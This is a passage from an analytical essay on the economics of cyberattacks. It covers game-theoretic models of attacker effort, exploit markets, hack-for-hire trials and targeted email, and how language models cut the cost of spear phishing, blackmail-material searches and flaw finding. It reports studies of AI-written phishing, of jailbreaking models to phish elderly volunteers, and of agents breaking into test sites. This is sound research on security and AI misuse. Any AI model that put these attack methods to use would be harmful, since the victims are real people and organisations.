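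Another weakness of Blotto is its winner-takes-all rule, under which the side that spends more on a target, even slightly, wins all of it. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* criticises an earlier Blotto model of phishing for this reason. Break-ins are probably closer to the smoother success functions, where an attacker who spends less than the defender sometimes succeeds.

### When each company protects only itself

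In all these games, one defender decides how to protect every target. But companies with similar assets usually make their own security decisions, and each would prefer that the attacker attack another company.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, model an attacker's choice among several targets as a weakest-target game. Each of N players chooses a level of protection between 0 and 1 and can also buy self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces the damage from a successful attack. The attacker then hits whoever has the least protection and always succeeds, and everyone else is unharmed. Grossklags and colleagues suggest the game fits an attacker who needs machines for sending spam and doesn't care whose they are.

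No fixed set of protection levels is stable. The least protected company can avoid being attacked by spending slightly more than the next company, which then has to do the same. Once protection costs more than it saves, one company stops spending on it, and the others can cut their spending to just above zero. In equilibrium, the companies therefore choose their protection levels at random.

Competing to avoid being the weakest target is extremely wasteful. Suppose that the expected loss from being the weakest is $10 million, full protection also costs $10 million, and insurance is too expensive to buy. With two companies, each spends $5 million on protection and loses $5 million to attacks, on average. With ten, each spends $9 million and loses $1 million. The ten together bear $100 million in costs, although the attacker does only $10 million of damage. The other $90 million goes to protection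 that only affects which company is attacked. Someone who could direct all ten would leave one unprotected and have the other nine spend next to nothing.

Cheap insurance reduces the waste, but less so in a large group. If it costs half the expected loss, each of two companies buys it half the time, while each of ten buys it only 7% of the time and otherwise takes the chance that it won't be the weakest. Insurance of this kind, such as a backup, is also little help against theft of a secret, because restoring a file doesn't remove the thief's copy.

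In a second version, the attacker still picks the weakest player, but that player's protection may stop the attack. If full protection costs no more than full insurance for every player, everyone protects fully and no attack succeeds. A single player with higher protection costs is enough to prevent this outcome, because that player prefers insurance and drops its protection. The others can then stay better protected than that player at almost no cost, and the contest starts again.

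The model leaves out the attacker's costs and any difference in what the companies are worth to him. It also assumes that he can tell which company is least protected. If he has to guess, a small improvement in protection no longer guarantees that he goes elsewhere, so companies have less reason to try to be slightly better protected than the others.

### Protecting before the attacker chooses

Defenders often have to move first, because a company builds its security over years and an attacker can study it before deciding what to do. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after an economist who used it to model a dominant firm and its followers. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) explains how to solve such a game backwards. The leader, here the defender, works out the follower's best reply to each possible move, then chooses the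 move whose reply suits the leader best.

In the example with one watched target, moving first does not raise the defender's expected loss as long as the attacker learns only the odds. The defender can announce that he watches the $100 million target two-thirds of the time, and his expected loss is still $33 million. If the attacker can see which target he is watching today, the loss rises to at least $50 million, because the attacker attacks the other one.

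The harder problem is that the attacker's values may differ from the defender's. Suppose the defender would lose $100 million on the first target and $50 million on the second, but the attacker would gain $50 million from the first and $100 million from the second. What happens depends on what the defender believes:

| What the defender assumes | What the attacker wants more | Defender's expected loss |
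|---|---|---|
| Nothing; he goes by his own losses | Either target | $33 million |
| The attacker wants the second target more | The second target | $17 million |
| The attacker wants the second target more | The first target | $67 million |

In the last two rows, the defender watches the second target almost two-thirds of the time. This halves his loss if he has judged the attacker correctly and doubles it if he hasn't. A defender who goes by his own losses gives up that possible saving, but his expected loss can't exceed $33 million, whatever the attacker wants. Paarporn and Marden make the same point about Blotto, where an equilibrium strategy limits the damage against any opponent.

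The guarantee covers only how to divide a given amount of defence. To decide how much to spend in total, and whether full deterrence is affordable, the defender needs to know what the attacker stands to gain. Iqbal and colleagues describe Bayesian games, in which players assign probabilities to what they can't observe, as the standard tool for this. A defender can make a choice based on a 70% chance of facing one kind of attacker and a 30% chance of facing another, but wrong percentages can lead to a poor choice.

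### Displacement and deterrence

Better protection can reduce total attack effort or shift it to other targets. The fixed-budget model shows how much of each to expect. Suppose the owner of the $100 million target improves its security, while the other targets stay at a λ of 0.02 and the attacker still has 100 person-months.

| λ of the $100 million target | Months spent on it | Its chance of a breach | Months spent on the $50 million target | Its chance of a breach | Attacker's expected gain |
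|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67 | 74% | 33 | 48% | $98 million |
| 0.01 | 67 | 49% | 33 | 49% | $73 million |
| 0.005 | 52 | 23% | 48 | 61% | $54 million |
| 0.002 | 18 | 3% | 82 | 81% | $44 million |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86% | $43 million |

The first doubling of the $100 million target's security diverts almost no effort to the other target, because the attacker still does best by spending as many months on the larger one as before. Most of the later improvements push the attacker towards the $50 million target, whose chance of a breach rises from 48% to 86% even though its owner has changed nothing. The attacker's expected gain still falls by more than half, so society is better off in this example even if all the effort moves to the smaller target. The added security would do less good if the two targets were worth nearly the same.

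Displacement happens in this example because the attacker has a limited number of person-months. If he could hire as many people as he liked at $25,000 a month, he would work on each target until an extra month would cost more than it brought in. He would spend 184 person-months on the $50 million target however well the other one was protected, and if better security made him work less on the $100 million target, he would buy fewer months in total. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* describes the resources of an attacker who can't cut his payroll as use-it-or-lose-it. A government team on fixed salaries, for example, saves no money by sitting idle, so better protection of one target frees it to work on the next best.

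When an attacker can substitute one target for another, securing one shifts his effort to the other, even when effort is easy to buy. In the example with λs of 0.02 and 0.03, suppose the easier company doubles its security, halving its λ to 0.015. An attacker with 100 person-months switches to its rival, and his chance of getting the secret falls only from 95% to 86%. Further improvements at the first company don't reduce that chance. If the secret is worth $100 million to him, he would give up altogether only if both companies had a λ of 0.00025 or less, making each at least 80 times as hard to breach as the harder one was at the start. The same would apply to AI companies with similar models.

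Most companies face both mass and dedicated attackers, and a single security improvement can affect the two in opposite ways. A mass attacker who wants any vulnerable machine moves on from a patched one, but a dedicated attacker may work harder, as the single-target model predicts for valuable targets. The company would then see far fewer attacks, but the remaining attackers would try harder, so counting attacks would exaggerate how much safer the company had become.

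When an attacker uses the same tool against several companies, one company's security can help protect the others because, as with Schechter and Smith's serial thief, each use risks exposing the flaw. With a 10% chance of exposure per use, an attacker with ten targets can expect to use his tool about 6.5 times instead of ten, and a 20% chance cuts that to 4.5. Spending on catching the attacker and telling others reduces what he can earn from all of them, whereas being slightly harder to break into than a rival mostly moves the attack to another target.

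## What measured attacks show about attacker effort

The models predict that attackers avoid unnecessary work, that tailoring an attack to one victim takes a lot of effort, that attackers tailor attacks to victims who look valuable, and that they work harder for bigger prizes. Outsiders rarely see how many hours an attacker works, so researchers infer effort from other evidence, such as which software flaws attackers exploit, what they charge, whom they email and how much they take.

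### Attackers who reuse old exploits

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that a mass attacker dislikes work, unlike the textbook attacker, who tries everything on his list. Writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw, takes a lot of work up front, so he keeps using an old one as long as it earns enough.

Here is a simplified version of their model. N machines run a program, and a new exploit would reach an extra share Δ of them that the attacker's old exploits can't. Each machine earns him r a month, owners patch at a rate μ, and he discounts future income at a rate δ. The new exploit is then worth

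r × N × Δ / (μ + δ)

and he should write it only if this is more than it costs. Suppose there are a million machines, each worth one cent a month, half the owners patch within six months (μ = 0.116), and δ is 1% a month. An exploit that reaches another 20% of machines is worth about $16,000, and one that reaches another 2% is worth about $1,600. If exploits cost $3,000, only the first is worth writing. A second flaw in the same version of a program adds no machines at all, because any machine open to one flaw is open to the other. A mass attacker should therefore ignore it, however severe it is.

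Allodi and colleagues also derive when the attacker will switch to a new exploit, but this part of the model is harder to accept. In their equations, the attacker keeps earning from the old exploit whether or not he has a new one, and the new one reaches the same extra machines whenever he releases it. He should therefore release it at once if it is profitable, and never otherwise. The delay in their solution comes from an added condition on marginal profit. Their verbal explanation is more convincing. As owners patch the old flaw, the attacker loses machines that he could regain with a new exploit, so he has more and more reason to write one.

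The researchers tested the model on records from Symantec, a security company, of attacks on more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They collected the records in July 2013, covering up to three years per computer. For pairs of attacks that hit the same computer at different times, they checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are 2.3 million observations of such pairs. The data contained only 1,573 different signatures, and the researchers dropped 112 that could have referred to more than one flaw.

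For every type of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. It took about 800 days for a machine to become as likely to face an attack on a new flaw as on the old one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attacks on two flaws in the same version were the rarest for browser plug-ins, as the model predicts, but results for servers were mixed.

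Attackers often used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the model. A single pair of flaws in version 7 accounted for this. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit took almost no effort to write.

The regressions are weaker evidence. With controls for the type of user, the coefficients have the signs the model predicts, but the fullest regression explains only 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. With more than two million observations, even tiny effects are statistically significant. An extra year between two attacks was associated with about 9% fewer machines attacked.

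Attackers may also reuse exploits for reasons other than saving work. Perhaps only a few people can write good ones, or attackers struggle to find suppliers. Allodi and colleagues doubt that so few people can write them, because many sellers compete in underground markets. Old attacks may also continue without anyone choosing to reuse them, since worms such as Conficker, which spread from computer to computer on their own, can keep attacking long after their creators have lost interest.

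The data are also old. Surnow writes in *Who Pays?*, an article on AI-powered attacks, that the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its weaponisation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. This suggests that new exploits have become much easier to write, though it doesn't show how soon mass attackers abandon old ones.

### What exploits sell for

If fixed costs hold attackers back, they should use expensive exploits less than cheap ones. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, tested this on a Russian criminal forum that he calls RuMarket. He needed about six months to build an identity that its administrators would admit. In the forum's records from July 2010 to April 2017, he found 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, which sellers offered in 38 packages.

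| Package | Number | Average price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit | 6 | $694 for about three weeks' rent | A web server that attacks visitors, with 2 to 11 exploits |
| Malware | 6 | $1,735 | Malicious software with 1 to 3 exploits built in |
| Stand-alone | 26 | $2,973 | 1 to 4 exploits that the buyer adapts and delivers himself |

The kits are the cheapest, although they contain the most exploits and spare renters most of the work. Their owners can spread the fixed cost over many renters. Kit rents also fell over the period, while malware packages became more expensive.

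The sellers also seem to have avoided hard work, since 55 of the 57 flaws needed little or no extra effort to exploit reliably. They didn't hurry either. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports that half of the stand-alone exploits reached the forum more than 75 days after the flaw became public, and half of those in kits took more than 294 days. After that, a typical exploit had about six months before a newer one for the same company's software appeared.

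He compared the forum with Symantec's list of flaws that attackers had exploited on a large scale. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that its flaw was on the list halved. For instance, if a $1,000 exploit has an 80% chance of being used at scale (odds of four to one), the same exploit would have a 67% chance at $2,000 and a 50% chance at $4,000. Exploits that drew twice as many replies on the forum had twice the odds.

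These are correlations, and both have other possible explanations. An exploit that works well will attract both discussion and use, whether or not the discussion leads to more use. Prices fall as exploits age, and an older exploit has had longer to turn up in Symantec's records. Still, about 84% of the exploits on sale were for flaws on Symantec's list, whereas Allodi cites an estimate that attackers exploit only about 15% of all disclosed flaws. Either criminals bought exploits from the forum's sellers, or the sellers were good at copying what criminals already used.

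He had to estimate the price of each exploit by dividing the price of a package equally among its contents, and he could see only advertised prices. RuMarket also didn't deal in zero-days or in tools for targeted attacks, so its prices reflect the mass market and don't show what a dedicated team would pay for a flaw nobody has patched.

### The price of one email account

For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues tried to buy targeted attacks on individuals and found a much less developed market. With Google's permission, they created 34 Gmail accounts for invented people and asked 27 services to break into them. Each person had a website, a colleague or partner, a phone number and an inbox of adapted emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company.

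Ten of the 27 services never replied, nine refused the work and three were scams. The other five accepted jobs to break into 11 accounts and attacked nine of them. They gained full access to four and obtained only the password for a fifth. The four full break-ins cost an average of $383 each. A stand-alone exploit on RuMarket cost about eight times as much, but could be used to attack thousands of machines.

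Most of the services charged only when they succeeded. Averaged over all attempts, including failures, their revenue was about $180 per attempt, roughly 25 times the $7.25 per victim that Herley allowed his targeted attacker, Klara. That figure includes profit, so the work itself may have cost less. Even so, Herley seems, if anything, to have underestimated the gap between mass and targeted attacks.

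The services that customers paid did little to tailor their attacks to each target. They sent about ten emails per target over up to 25 days, and many emails followed templates that imitated a warning from Google, a bank or a government agency. Only one service found personal details on a target's website without the customer's help. Another began with a fake login page that collected just a password. When Google also asked for a code from the target's phone, the service asked the customer for the phone number and sent a page that collected both the password and the code. Targeted attackers, like mass attackers, seem to start with the method that takes the least effort and add work only when it fails.

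The researchers sometimes clicked on the links and typed in the codes, so four successes out of nine does not measure how often real people would fall for these emails. Google's records of real targets suggest its defences stopped many attempts. The attackers supplied a correct phone code for 34% of the accounts where Google asked for one, and tried a median of seven times per account before they got in or gave up.

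Prices rose with the difficulty of the job. Services often doubled their price when they learned that an account needed a phone code. One raised its advertised price for Gmail accounts from $123 to $384 between early 2017 and October 2018, while charging far less for Mail.ru accounts. Mirian and colleagues suggest that the price rose because Google's defences had improved and because a shrinking market left fewer customers to share the fixed costs.

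The services advertised one price per email provider, whoever owned the account. The target's value therefore mattered to the customer but not to the hacker, who didn't need to search for rich victims or turn stolen emails into cash. A customer who wants one particular person's emails can't use a stranger's instead, which helps explain why anyone would pay $383 for a kind of access that sold for a few dollars in bulk. Herley's claim that ordinary people aren't worth a targeted attack applies to thieves, but it may not hold for someone with a private reason to read a particular inbox.

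Such customers appear to have been rare. Google found 372 real accounts that three of the services had targeted in seven months, or about 640 a year at that rate. Ready-made phishing kits affected more than 12 million users a year, nearly 19,000 times as many. The figure of 372 is a minimum, because Google couldn't count people who ignored the emails, and other services may have had customers.

### Who receives targeted email

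The selection model predicts that targeted attacks will fall on people with visible signs of value. *Are You at Risk?* (Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues, 2015) used a case-control study, a method from medicine, to see which organisations attract such attacks. It compared 3,183 organisations that had received at least one targeted email attack with 15,915 chosen at random from those that had received only ordinary malware in 2013. All of them used the same company's email scanner.

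An odds ratio above 1 means that a group appears among the victims more than its presence in the comparison group would suggest.

| Group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| National security and international affairs | 22.6 |
| Chemicals | 2.9 |
| Banks and other deposit-takers | 2.7 |
| Real estate | 0.75 |
| Legal services | 0.58 |
| Specialist building trades | 0.24 |
| Over 5,000 employees | 27.1 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 employees | 14.1 |
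| 251 to 1,000 employees | 4.9 |
| 1 to 250 employees | 0.85 |

The results by sector fit the prediction reasonably well, although the first figure is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 56). An outsider can easily guess that a defence ministry has more secrets than a plasterer.

The effect of size is harder to interpret, because a larger organisation has more inboxes and needs only one targeted email to count as a victim. Suppose every employee has a one in 10,000 chance of receiving such an email in a year. A firm of 100 then has a 1% chance of becoming a victim and a firm of 10,000 has a 63% chance, an odds ratio of about 171. The study therefore doesn't show that attackers prefer large firms, since attackers who picked employees at random could produce an even larger effect than the one in the table.

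Thonnard and colleagues also compared 4,150 targeted employees with 12,031 others at 82 of the organisations. Executives were more likely than average to receive a targeted attack (odds ratio 1.45), but managers (2.63) and support staff (3.46) were even more likely to. The fixed-budget model can explain why executives did not rank highest, because its attacker cares about the product of value and ease, λV, rather than value alone. An assistant may have access to the boss's files and probably opens attachments from strangers as part of the job.

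Visibility seemed to matter less consistently. Employees with no LinkedIn connections had an odds ratio of 0.05, and those with up to 250 had one of 8.7, but the ratio fell to 0.62 for those with more than 500. These figures may reflect the researchers' matching process as much as the attackers' behavior, because the researchers could include only people whose LinkedIn profiles they had matched to a work email address, and they found some of their results by country confusing.

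In a follow-up covering the first three months of 2014, one in 2.4 of the national security organisations received a targeted attack, compared with one in 18.9 of the real estate firms. So did one in 1.4 of the largest organisations and one in 8.2 of the smallest. But many of the organisations had been chosen for the study because they were victims in 2013, so the high rates partly reflect attackers returning to earlier victims. New victims were slightly rarer among the largest organisations (one in 17) than among the smallest (one in 13), perhaps because attackers had already reached most of the large ones.

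Mass attackers don't treat everyone alike either. Simoiu (2020), in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, measured more than 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails to Gmail users. The campaigns were short and at first looked indiscriminate, but the risk differed with people's demographics, location and use of email. This conflicts with the simplest mass-attack model, in which the attacker emails everyone as often as he can. He may choose some groups deliberately because they pay better, or his list may just include more of some kinds of people than others.

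### Ransoms and the Bybit theft

Law firms were unlikely to receive targeted email in 2013, but in 2026 one firm, Weil, Gotshal & Manges, paid hackers $19 million, according to Surnow. One case doesn't establish a trend, but extortionists, unlike spies, can profit from documents that matter only to their owner.

Surnow also lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023. Clop's confirmed payments in its 2025 campaign averaged about $1.4 million. The three large ransoms are well known because they were unusual, so they don't show what a typical victim pays. They also don't show whether attackers worked harder on these companies than on others.

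A data breach cost Equifax, a consumer credit company, at least $1.8 billion in short-term expenses, legal settlements and court-ordered security work, but the thieves could not collect any of that money.

Attackers' effort depends on a target's security as well as its value. Surnow describes "big-game hunting", in which attackers concentrate on rich companies and countries, but she expects that the heaviest losses may eventually fall on small and foreign firms because they have less access to good defences. Both can be true in the fixed-budget model, where an attacker may do better to start with a small, poorly protected company than with a rich one much harder to break into.

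Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest example of a target that could repay a dedicated team. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from it in February 2025, almost twice the roughly $820 million in ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced for the whole year. At the $25,000 per person-month used earlier, $1.5 billion would pay a team of 100 for 50 years. The thieves still have to launder the cryptocurrency, but even if they kept only a tenth of it, they could pay that team for five years.

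A state can therefore afford a team that almost always fails, as long as the team occasionally succeeds against a target this large. The theft alone doesn't show how many other exchanges the hackers attacked without success or how long they worked on this one.

The theft doesn't show which success function is right, either. Under the same assumptions as before, a $1.5 billion target would attract about 355 person-months of work with the exponential form and 1,680 with the ratio form, and the theft would have been hugely profitable either way. To distinguish between the two forms, researchers would need to know how many people worked on the theft and for how long, and ideally the same figures for teams that failed.

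### Attacks missing from the data

Most of these data cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and careful attackers work hard to avoid being noticed. Suppose a security company's customers face 1,000 crude attacks and 200 careful ones, and the company detects 80% of the crude attacks but only 5% of the careful ones. It will record 800 crude attacks and 10 careful ones, so careful attacks will make up about 1% of its records but 17% of all attacks on its customers.

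Undetected attacks could distort each study differently. A new exploit enters Symantec's records only after the company learns to recognise it, so estimates of how long attackers keep using old exploits are probably too high. The case-control study counted an organisation as untouched if the scanner found no targeted email, so its comparison group may include victims of the most skilled attackers. If those attackers prefer defence ministries, the true odds ratio for national security is higher than 22.6. Law firms would also have been less safe in 2013 than they appeared if the attackers prefer them.

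Some victims also have no one to notice or report attacks. In *Targeted Threat Index*, Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues studied malicious emails sent over four years to ten civil society organisations, most of them concerned with China and Tibet. They describe attacks on such organisations as frequent but underreported. The malware was fairly simple, and the senders put more effort into making the emails convincing. A model based on money fits these attacks poorly because the attackers' motives were political. Targeted attacks also don't have to be technically advanced, so a researcher who looks only for sophisticated malware will miss some of the most persistent attackers.

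Counting attacks can mislead even when the records are complete. Allodi cites a study of 20 zero-days in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen each. Those others barely affect the total, but any of them may have been part of a long campaign against a few valuable targets, and a single success could have been worth more than all the mass attacks combined.

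Undetected attacks are unlikely to change the conclusion that most people face only mass attacks. For hired break-ins to be as common as phishing from ready-made kits, Google would have to have missed nearly 19,000 of them for every one it found. The division of money and effort between mass and targeted attacks is much less certain. The $1.5 billion Bybit theft brought in about as much as 540,000 campaigns like the pharmacy spammer's, so a few undetected successes against large targets could matter more than millions of undetected emails. The large thefts most likely to be missing from the data are thefts of information, because a company still has its files after someone copies them, which makes the theft harder to notice than missing money.

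## How AI changes the cost of tailored attacks

Human time was the attacker's largest expense in most of the earlier examples. Klara, the targeted attacker, spent an hour on each victim, the Nigerian fraudster spent $20 on each correspondence, and a dedicated team cost $25,000 per person-month. Language models can now do part of this work, which lowers the cost of researching victims, deciding whom to pursue, finding software flaws and turning access into money. Other costs remain. An attacker who uses a model to write a million emails still needs money mules to profit from them.

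### Depth or breadth

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025), Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers had to choose between depth and breadth only because human labour was expensive. They expect attackers to manage both at once, because a language model can adapt to whatever is on each victim's machine.

Their argument rests on a simple equation:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims affected) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

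This is Herley's reward formula with the set-up cost subtracted. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 users, each worth $5 to an attacker, and a flaw that costs $10,000 to find and exploit. The attack loses $5,000. If an AI model cuts that cost to $1,000, the attack makes $4,000. If the cost stays at $10,000 but the AI model tailors the demand to each victim and raises the profit per user from $5 to $20, the attack makes $10,000.

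Carlini and colleagues expect both changes. With the first, attackers would target rarely used software, which neither criminals nor honest researchers had much reason to examine before. With the second, they would replace the standard ransom demand with the threat each victim would pay most to avoid.

They think models' mistakes matter little, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. But their equation shows that his profit falls by more than 10%, since his costs stay the same. In the last example, a 10% failure rate cuts the profit by 20%, from $10,000 to $8,000. Failures may also alert defenders.

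### Turning access into gain

To test the second change, the researchers searched half a million emails from 150 Enron employees for passwords. They compared language models with an older tool that companies use to find sensitive data.

| | Older tool | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Share of results that were really passwords | Just under 70% | Over 95% |

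The models found about twice as many passwords for at least 40 times the price. For an attacker who could use either method, each extra password would cost 20 to 33 cents, based on these rounded figures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the models are worth using if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Access to an ordinary person's accounts sold for a median of $5 to $7 on the markets that Nurmi and colleagues studied, so the models could pay for themselves if one extra password in ten opened an account that sold at those prices. But the emails are more than 20 years old, and people send far fewer passwords by email now.

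The models' advantage was larger in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the older tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English total, while the models' results changed by no more than 6%.

Looking for blackmail material cost much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's emails and correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. No other model could do this reliably, and running Claude on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or $20 per employee if the total were $3,000. A search of a million public images, at about a cent each, found 12 that contained sensitive financial information, or one for about every $800 spent.

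The researchers acknowledge that neither search would be an obvious way to make money at those prices, but they expect the prices to fall. GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price and was better at finding passwords. A similar fall would reduce the $20 per employee to 20 cents. Herley's attacker often couldn't tell whether a computer held anything valuable, but at 20 cents he could afford to check every one he broke into.

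### Trials of automated spear phishing

Spear phishing emails are phishing emails tailored to the recipient. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Hazell estimated that a model could write 1,000 of them for $10 in under two hours, but he didn't test them on real people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written emails on 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities. The study's tool looked up each volunteer online, wrote an email and sent it.

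| Type of email | Share who clicked the link | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% | One email for the whole group |
| Written by human experts | 54% | One email for the whole group |
| Fully automated | 54% | None; about 4 cents per email in model fees |
| Automated, with a human check | 56% | About one to three minutes per email |

The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the people and profiled the wrong person 4% of the time. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they took about 34 minutes per person. At the minimum wage that Herley assumed, that time cost about $4.10, or 100 times as much as the automated version.

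The trial is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems. The human experts wrote one email offering research jobs in any subject and sent it to everyone in their group, rather than spending 34 minutes on each person. It worked as well as the individually researched emails. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse with a more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could be between about 35% and 72%. A click also earns the attacker nothing unless the victim then gives something away.

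There is better evidence that models can match human writers. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which model-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

Success rates can be much lower with another audience. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails. The emails were templates, not based on research into each recipient, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether human-written emails would have done better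 or worse.

Personal detail seems to make emails look less suspicious. Readers in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tended to be less suspicious of model-written emails they found more personalised. But they were rating examples for a study, and people may be less attentive at work. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that not all cheap messages are equally convincing.

### Herley's comparison at four cents per victim

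Klara can reach 70,000 people for $2,800 at four cents each, compared with 386 people for the same money when she spent an hour on each. Carl, the mass attacker, still reaches 350 million, but the ratio of his reach to hers falls from about 907,000 to 5,000.

| Carl's attack | Yield Klara needs at $7.25 per victim | Yield Klara needs at 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam | 7.3% (one in 14) | 0.04% (one in 2,500) |
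| Greeting-card spam that infects computers | Impossible | 1.9% |
| Phishing with a 16% yield | Impossible | Impossible |

The boundary moves by a factor of 181, enough to make Klara competitive with both kinds of spam. If her yield is 4.5 times Carl's, she now needs victims worth about 1,100 times the average, down from 200,000 times. In the middle one of the three invented populations from Herley's comparison, about 1,800 people out of 350 million are worth that much, up from none.

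If Klara only has to cover her own costs, many more people become worth attacking. If one click in ten brings in money, she profits from anyone worth more than 74 cents to her at the 54% click rate, or more than about $9 at the older volunteers' rate of 4.5% per email. The $9 threshold is close to the $10 that applied when she spent an hour on each victim and succeeded 72% of the time. Ordinary people may therefore be unprofitable targets even when emails are cheap, because a low success rate can cancel most of the saving.

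A small amount of human work can also make the boundary move less. If Klara spends one minute checking each email, her cost per email rises from 4 to 16 cents, and the boundary moves by a factor of 45 instead of 181. If she instead spends ten minutes on each person who clicks, and 54% do, her average cost per email is about 69 cents and the factor is only about ten.

The attacker also has to build or buy the tool. If it costs a hypothetical $20,000, using it becomes cheaper than spending an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim after about 2,800 victims. Emailing 10,000 people then costs $20,400 and emailing 20,000 costs $20,800, so her attack is scalable by Herley's definition until she reaches several hundred thousand people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences, provided the attacker recovers the development cost.

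The tool is less useful to Carl. If personalising his emails raised his yield 4.5-fold, he could afford to spend at most $0.000028 more on each one, and the tool's price of four cents per email is about 1,400 times that. Emails selling pills to strangers will probably stay generic until personalising them becomes far cheaper.

### Pursuing less promising victims

The Nigerian fraudster used an outlandish email to put off people who would waste his time. Heiding and Lermen argue that AI models can sustain a conversation for days or weeks and gradually win a victim's trust. They didn't test this, but if models can do it, the fraudster has less reason to be selective.

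In the earlier example, only the outlandish email made a profit at $20 per correspondence. If a model could handle each correspondence for 50 cents, the plausible email would make about $155,000 and the outlandish one about $99,500. The plausible email is more profitable when a correspondence costs less than about $6.60.

In the selection model, one success in 4,000 is then enough, so the signs the fraudster relies on need to be only 25 times as common among viable people as among others, compared with 1,000 times before. He would start to pursue people who had previously been too cautious to be worth the effort. Decoys would also do less damage, since it would take about 310,000 of them to wipe out the profit from the plausible email, compared with 3,950 for the outlandish one at the old price. Defenders could run the decoys on models too, but if they also paid 50 cents per conversation,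 wiping out the fraudster's profit would cost them about as much as he stood to make.

### The cost of finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270 in model fees. The model reported 54 flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 in model fees, or at least 9 cents per user of the extension, about the price of an infected computer in Herley's sources.

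The $90 doesn't include the work of checking the reports. If someone spent an hour on each of the 54 reports at $50 an hour, the cost per serious flaw would be $990. The model also couldn't write and test working exploits by itself. The researchers concluded that the attack probably wasn't profitable yet, noting that companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of the same kind of flaw.

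Later models got further without help. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, tested models from mid to late 2025 on ten websites built for the study and based on real break-ins. The models broke into nine. Including failed attempts, a success cost less than $1 on six of these sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. The original flaws behind seven of the nine had earned bounties totalling $80,300, while breaking into all seven test sites once cost at most $34 in total.

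This comparison favors the models, because each site was certain to contain a flaw and the models could tell when they had succeeded. When the researchers gave them all the sites at once, without saying where to look, the models solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The figures also exclude the cost of developing the agent (a model that can use software tools by itself), adapting it to a target and having people supervise it.

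The cost of a successful attack still depends on the share of targets that are vulnerable. At about $2 per run and a 45% success rate on sites with a flaw, each success costs about $4.40 if every site has one and about $4,400 if only one in 1,000 does.

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation in which an agent spent about an hour looking for how an intruder had got in and found nothing. The agent had started with a few clues and didn't look much beyond them. After watching it fail, a human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes.

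By spring 2026, AI models could complete hacking exercises that most people had failed a year earlier, even with a chatbot's help. RAND had given novices and technically skilled people eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a coding agent, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour with newer models, for less than $20 in total. One model used progress that another had left on the target system, so some results might have cost more on a fresh system.

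No one was defending the systems in these exercises. Sperisen and colleagues cite a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report suggests that models may soon master the institute's simulated networks, which also lack active defenders. Beating such a network shows that a model can link many steps of an attack, but the cost of a real break-in also depends on how often defenders notice the attacker and force them to start again.

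### Attackers who already had resources

Carlini and colleagues expected the models of May 2025 to help states little, since they said states already had all the resources they needed. They also thought the models were too far behind human experts at finding and exploiting flaws to help sophisticated groups much.

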